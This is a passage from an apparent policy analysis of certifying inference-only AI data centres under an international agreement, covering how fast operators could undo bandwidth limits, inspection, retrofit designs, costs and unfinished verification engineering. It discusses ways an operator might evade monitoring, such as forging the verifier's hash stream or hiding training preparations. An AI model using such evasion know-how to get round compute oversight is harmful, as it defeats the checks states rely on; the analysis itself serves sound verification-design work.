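An operator that openly leaves the agreement only has to undo the limits, and how long this takes depends on how engineers imposed them. Nobody seems to have timed it. The estimates below, for the same 2,778 racks, assume ten minutes to bypass a device, five minutes to refit a cable, and one back-end cable per GPU.

| How the limit works | What the operator has to do | Rough time |
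|---|---|---|
| A setting on each network card | change the setting | minutes |
| A separate device on each rack's cable | bypass 2,778 devices | one working day for 60 technicians |
| Slow links everywhere, back-end network removed | refit 200,000 cables and their switches | two weeks for 200 technicians, if the parts are at hand |
| Weights fixed in the chip's wiring | replace the accelerators | months at least |

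Removing the back-end network adds almost nothing to this delay if the front-end network is capped but physically fast. A certificate meant to delay a return to training therefore has to require that the front-end links be physically slow and that the removed switches leave the site. Having to order new switches could lengthen the delay from two weeks to months.

Once the limits are gone, 200,000 GPUs running at 10^15 operations per second each would take under an hour and a half to pass 10^24 FLOP and about six days to pass 10^26.

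An open break would at least be obvious, because the taps' stream of hashes would stop. Cankaya points out that to hide this, an operator would have to make the verifier's own hardware produce plausible forged hashes. Preparations give earlier warning. Inspectors at the gate are well placed to notice a delivery of thousands of network cables, but they would be less likely to notice engineers elsewhere preparing training code and data. Electricity use might reveal little, because a busy inference site already draws a lot of power.

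Other governments would still need some way to respond. Kokotajlo argues, in the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that the world may have ten or even a hundred times more computing power by the time a deal fails, so the race would resume faster than before. Under Plan A, the data centres built after the deal would therefore be destroyed if it collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives two ways to do this. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new sites. Alternatively, each could build its new sites in third countries, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would kill nobody and be less likely to start a world war.

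Neither idea suits an inference-only facility well. Hospitals and firms would depend on the facility, so a kill switch would give a rival or a hacker power over much of a country's economy. A site abroad has the same weakness in a milder form. But designers can't treat the deal's collapse as a remote possibility. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is a little over 6% a year at a constant rate.

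### Retrofit and new construction

Any agreement that began with a pause would have to deal with existing data centres, so Cankaya wants a system that uses parts already on sale and can be installed in weeks or months. MIRI tolerates small leaks through side channels because this makes the defences far cheaper and quicker to install.

A retrofit has to work around earlier design choices, such as disks in every rack, fibre links with no light to spare for a splitter, and pods of thousands of chips. An architect who knew about the certificate could avoid all of these and put each pod in its own shielded room with one short, visible cable. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also counts planning and construction among the stages that determine how secure a data centre is. Inspectors would need to be there from the start of construction, because it is easy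 to hide something in a wall while the facility is being built.

Changes to the computing hardware have to start earlier still. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* notes that engineers can alter software at almost any point, but have to settle changes to a chip or its circuit board early in the design. It suggests software changes for most of Nvidia's Rubin chips and new boards for the next generation, Feynman. One possible addition to the board is a small processor that hashes each set of weights sent to the accelerator and counts the distinct sets. A few thousand would be consistent with serving models, while a huge number would point to training. The essay concedes that this is imperfect. An operator might, for example, update the weights inside the accelerator's own memory, where the processor would not count them.

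The most developed plan for a new building is *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) from RAND, which also proposed the "Fixed Set". It describes a facility that would protect models from the most capable state attackers, a standard called Security Level 5. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts. Some of the links between them are data diodes, which are physically one-way, such as a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Formal verification would prove mathematically that the protocols for moving data between parts behave as specified. Engineers would leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, keep its software fixed and admit few people. RAND considers all this possible today with proven technology and urges others to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

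Much of this would be useful to a verifier. Approved models could be loaded through a data diode that only lets data in. Fixed software would prevent most of the problems that old versions cause for the audit cluster. Operators also have their own reason to pay for such a building, because a link too slow to carry training gradients would also be too slow for a thief to copy the models out.

But RAND designed the facility to protect its owner's models from theft, not to prove anything to a rival. The owner chooses the hardware, holds the keys and decides who may enter, and nothing would stop the owner from training. The access restrictions would also keep inspectors out. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, engineers working on network taps found a possible conflict with Security Level 5 rules on encrypted traffic and discussed ways around it. A cap avoids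 the conflict, but replay eventually requires the unencrypted data.

RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections and fixed software make them a poor fit for general use. Those uses would cover a small part of the world's inference, but they might be enough for a first certified site if the owner agreed to let a rival choose some of the equipment.

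### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén and her or his co-authors' main evidence on this point is historical.

A study of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015 found that in treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47% of cases, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Such organisations relied far more on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring.

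For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would constantly monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse anybody. Governments have historically been unwilling to demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

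Automatic triggers need reliable alarms, which nobody has yet. At a large site, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would trigger an inspection every day. A trigger that required two unrelated signs, such as missing hashes and an unexplained delivery, would be more practical. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are useful here because they are largely independent. One layer uses functions built into the chips, others use external devices such as network taps and analogue sensors, and the rest depend on people, including whistle-blowers. A full version of any layer could check compliance on its own, so each can expose a failure in another.

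Plan A would begin with the United States and China. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verify the results. Judging by the older treaties, the first inspectors would therefore probably come from the two governments. Cankaya would let the operator insist on teams whose members come from different backgrounds and monitor one another.

These people may be hard to find. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people who judge whether a strange result is a fault or a violation need to be machine-learning experts, though guards and cable inspectors don't.

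Ordinary security standards could cover the more routine parts of the job, such as control of visitors and suppliers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, reviews threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) does something similar for sites that train leading models, and treats foreign states and disloyal insiders as the main threats. In an inference-only facility the main concern is that the owner will break the rules, so an auditor would need different tests.

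### What it would cost

Plan A puts the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which Rodriguez and Cox put at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. By these estimates the equipment is affordable, and the cost of taps on the outside links, at under 0.01%, is negligible.

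Lost time could easily cost more than the equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million, or over 5% of its total value. At that rate, a week's delay costs roughly $10 million, or 0.1%. Waiting ten weeks for inspectors would cost about as much as the upper end of Plan A's hardware estimate. Daily wipes of working memory would also take up 3% of the machines' time for as long as the site operates.

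Inspectors' wages would be small by comparison at a single site, but not across the whole system. If 100 large sites each had a resident team of 30, as at Votkinsk, the payroll would be $390 million a year at the top of today's pay range for inspectors, and $1.5 billion at $500,000 each. Within a few years, total wages could exceed the initial cost of the hardware.

For a facility with up to 1% of extra hardware, a month's delay and daily wipes, the total is between 3.5% and 5%. This figure is very rough because it adds shares of construction cost, lifetime value and running time. It also leaves out slower software and lost conversation caches, which could add more than everything else combined. A certificate based only on a cap and regular inspections would avoid the wipes and might keep the total near 1%.

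*Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and government policy in the near future could reduce the cost and the security worries, and so make an agreement easier to reach later.

### What engineers still have to build

Amodo Design has graded 17 pieces of engineering that taps and replay would need under Plan A. *Fides* reports four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one, memory wipes, as uncertain. That adds up to 18, so the tally probably counts memory wipes twice. Either way, fewer than a quarter are active. The table lists each piece whose grade *Fides* reports, with the entries it would support.

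| Piece of work | Grade | Entry in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New types of tap, and bandwidth limits | not started | bandwidth cap |
| Inference software with reproducible results | not started | allowed models |
| Reproducible network traffic | not started | allowed models |
| Methods of replay | active | allowed models |
| Workarounds for results that vary | active | allowed models |
| Security of the replay servers | not on track | allowed models |
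| Wardens against covert signals | not on track | hidden channels |
| Memory wipes | uncertain | computation accounted for |
| Reporting results to the verifier | not on track | all |

"Not started" seems harsh for bandwidth limits, given Amodo's own prototype, although a certificate needs a device that the operator can't quietly reprogram.

Six more pieces are purely physical: passive optical taps, traffic capture at the replay servers, the path from the model store to the racks, tap installation, physical security and audits, and shielding against side channels. *Fides* can't help with those because it is a software testbed. It demonstrates the logic of several other pieces on simulated records of GPU activity, which helps find mistakes in a protocol but doesn't advance the hardware.

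These gaps block different certificates. A certificate for only a bandwidth cap would need five of the 17 pieces: the limiter, its installation, physical security, the one-way path for loading models, and a way to report results. None requires new science, and Scher and Thiergart expected the networking hardware to take less than two years. The slowdown factor stated with the cap would remain a guess until somebody ran the missing large training experiment.

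The allowed-model entry is further off, mainly because no operator will hand over weights and customers' conversations to replay servers whose security is "not on track". Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for these servers. The lack of reproducible inference software may matter less than its grade implies, given Cankaya's results with ordinary software.

For a ban on all training, the biggest obstacle is accounting for unrecorded computation. Nobody could truthfully fill in the certificate's entry on it today, because wipes are slow, proofs of memory don't yet work on a busy inference server, and engineers have only a paper design for sealing the racks.

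Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on AI verification, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on verification technology for international agreements had been under £15 million. Milton admits to "talking our own book", since Amodo would benefit from more funding. Even if the true spending were twice as high, it would be about what a month's delay costs one 100-megawatt data centre.
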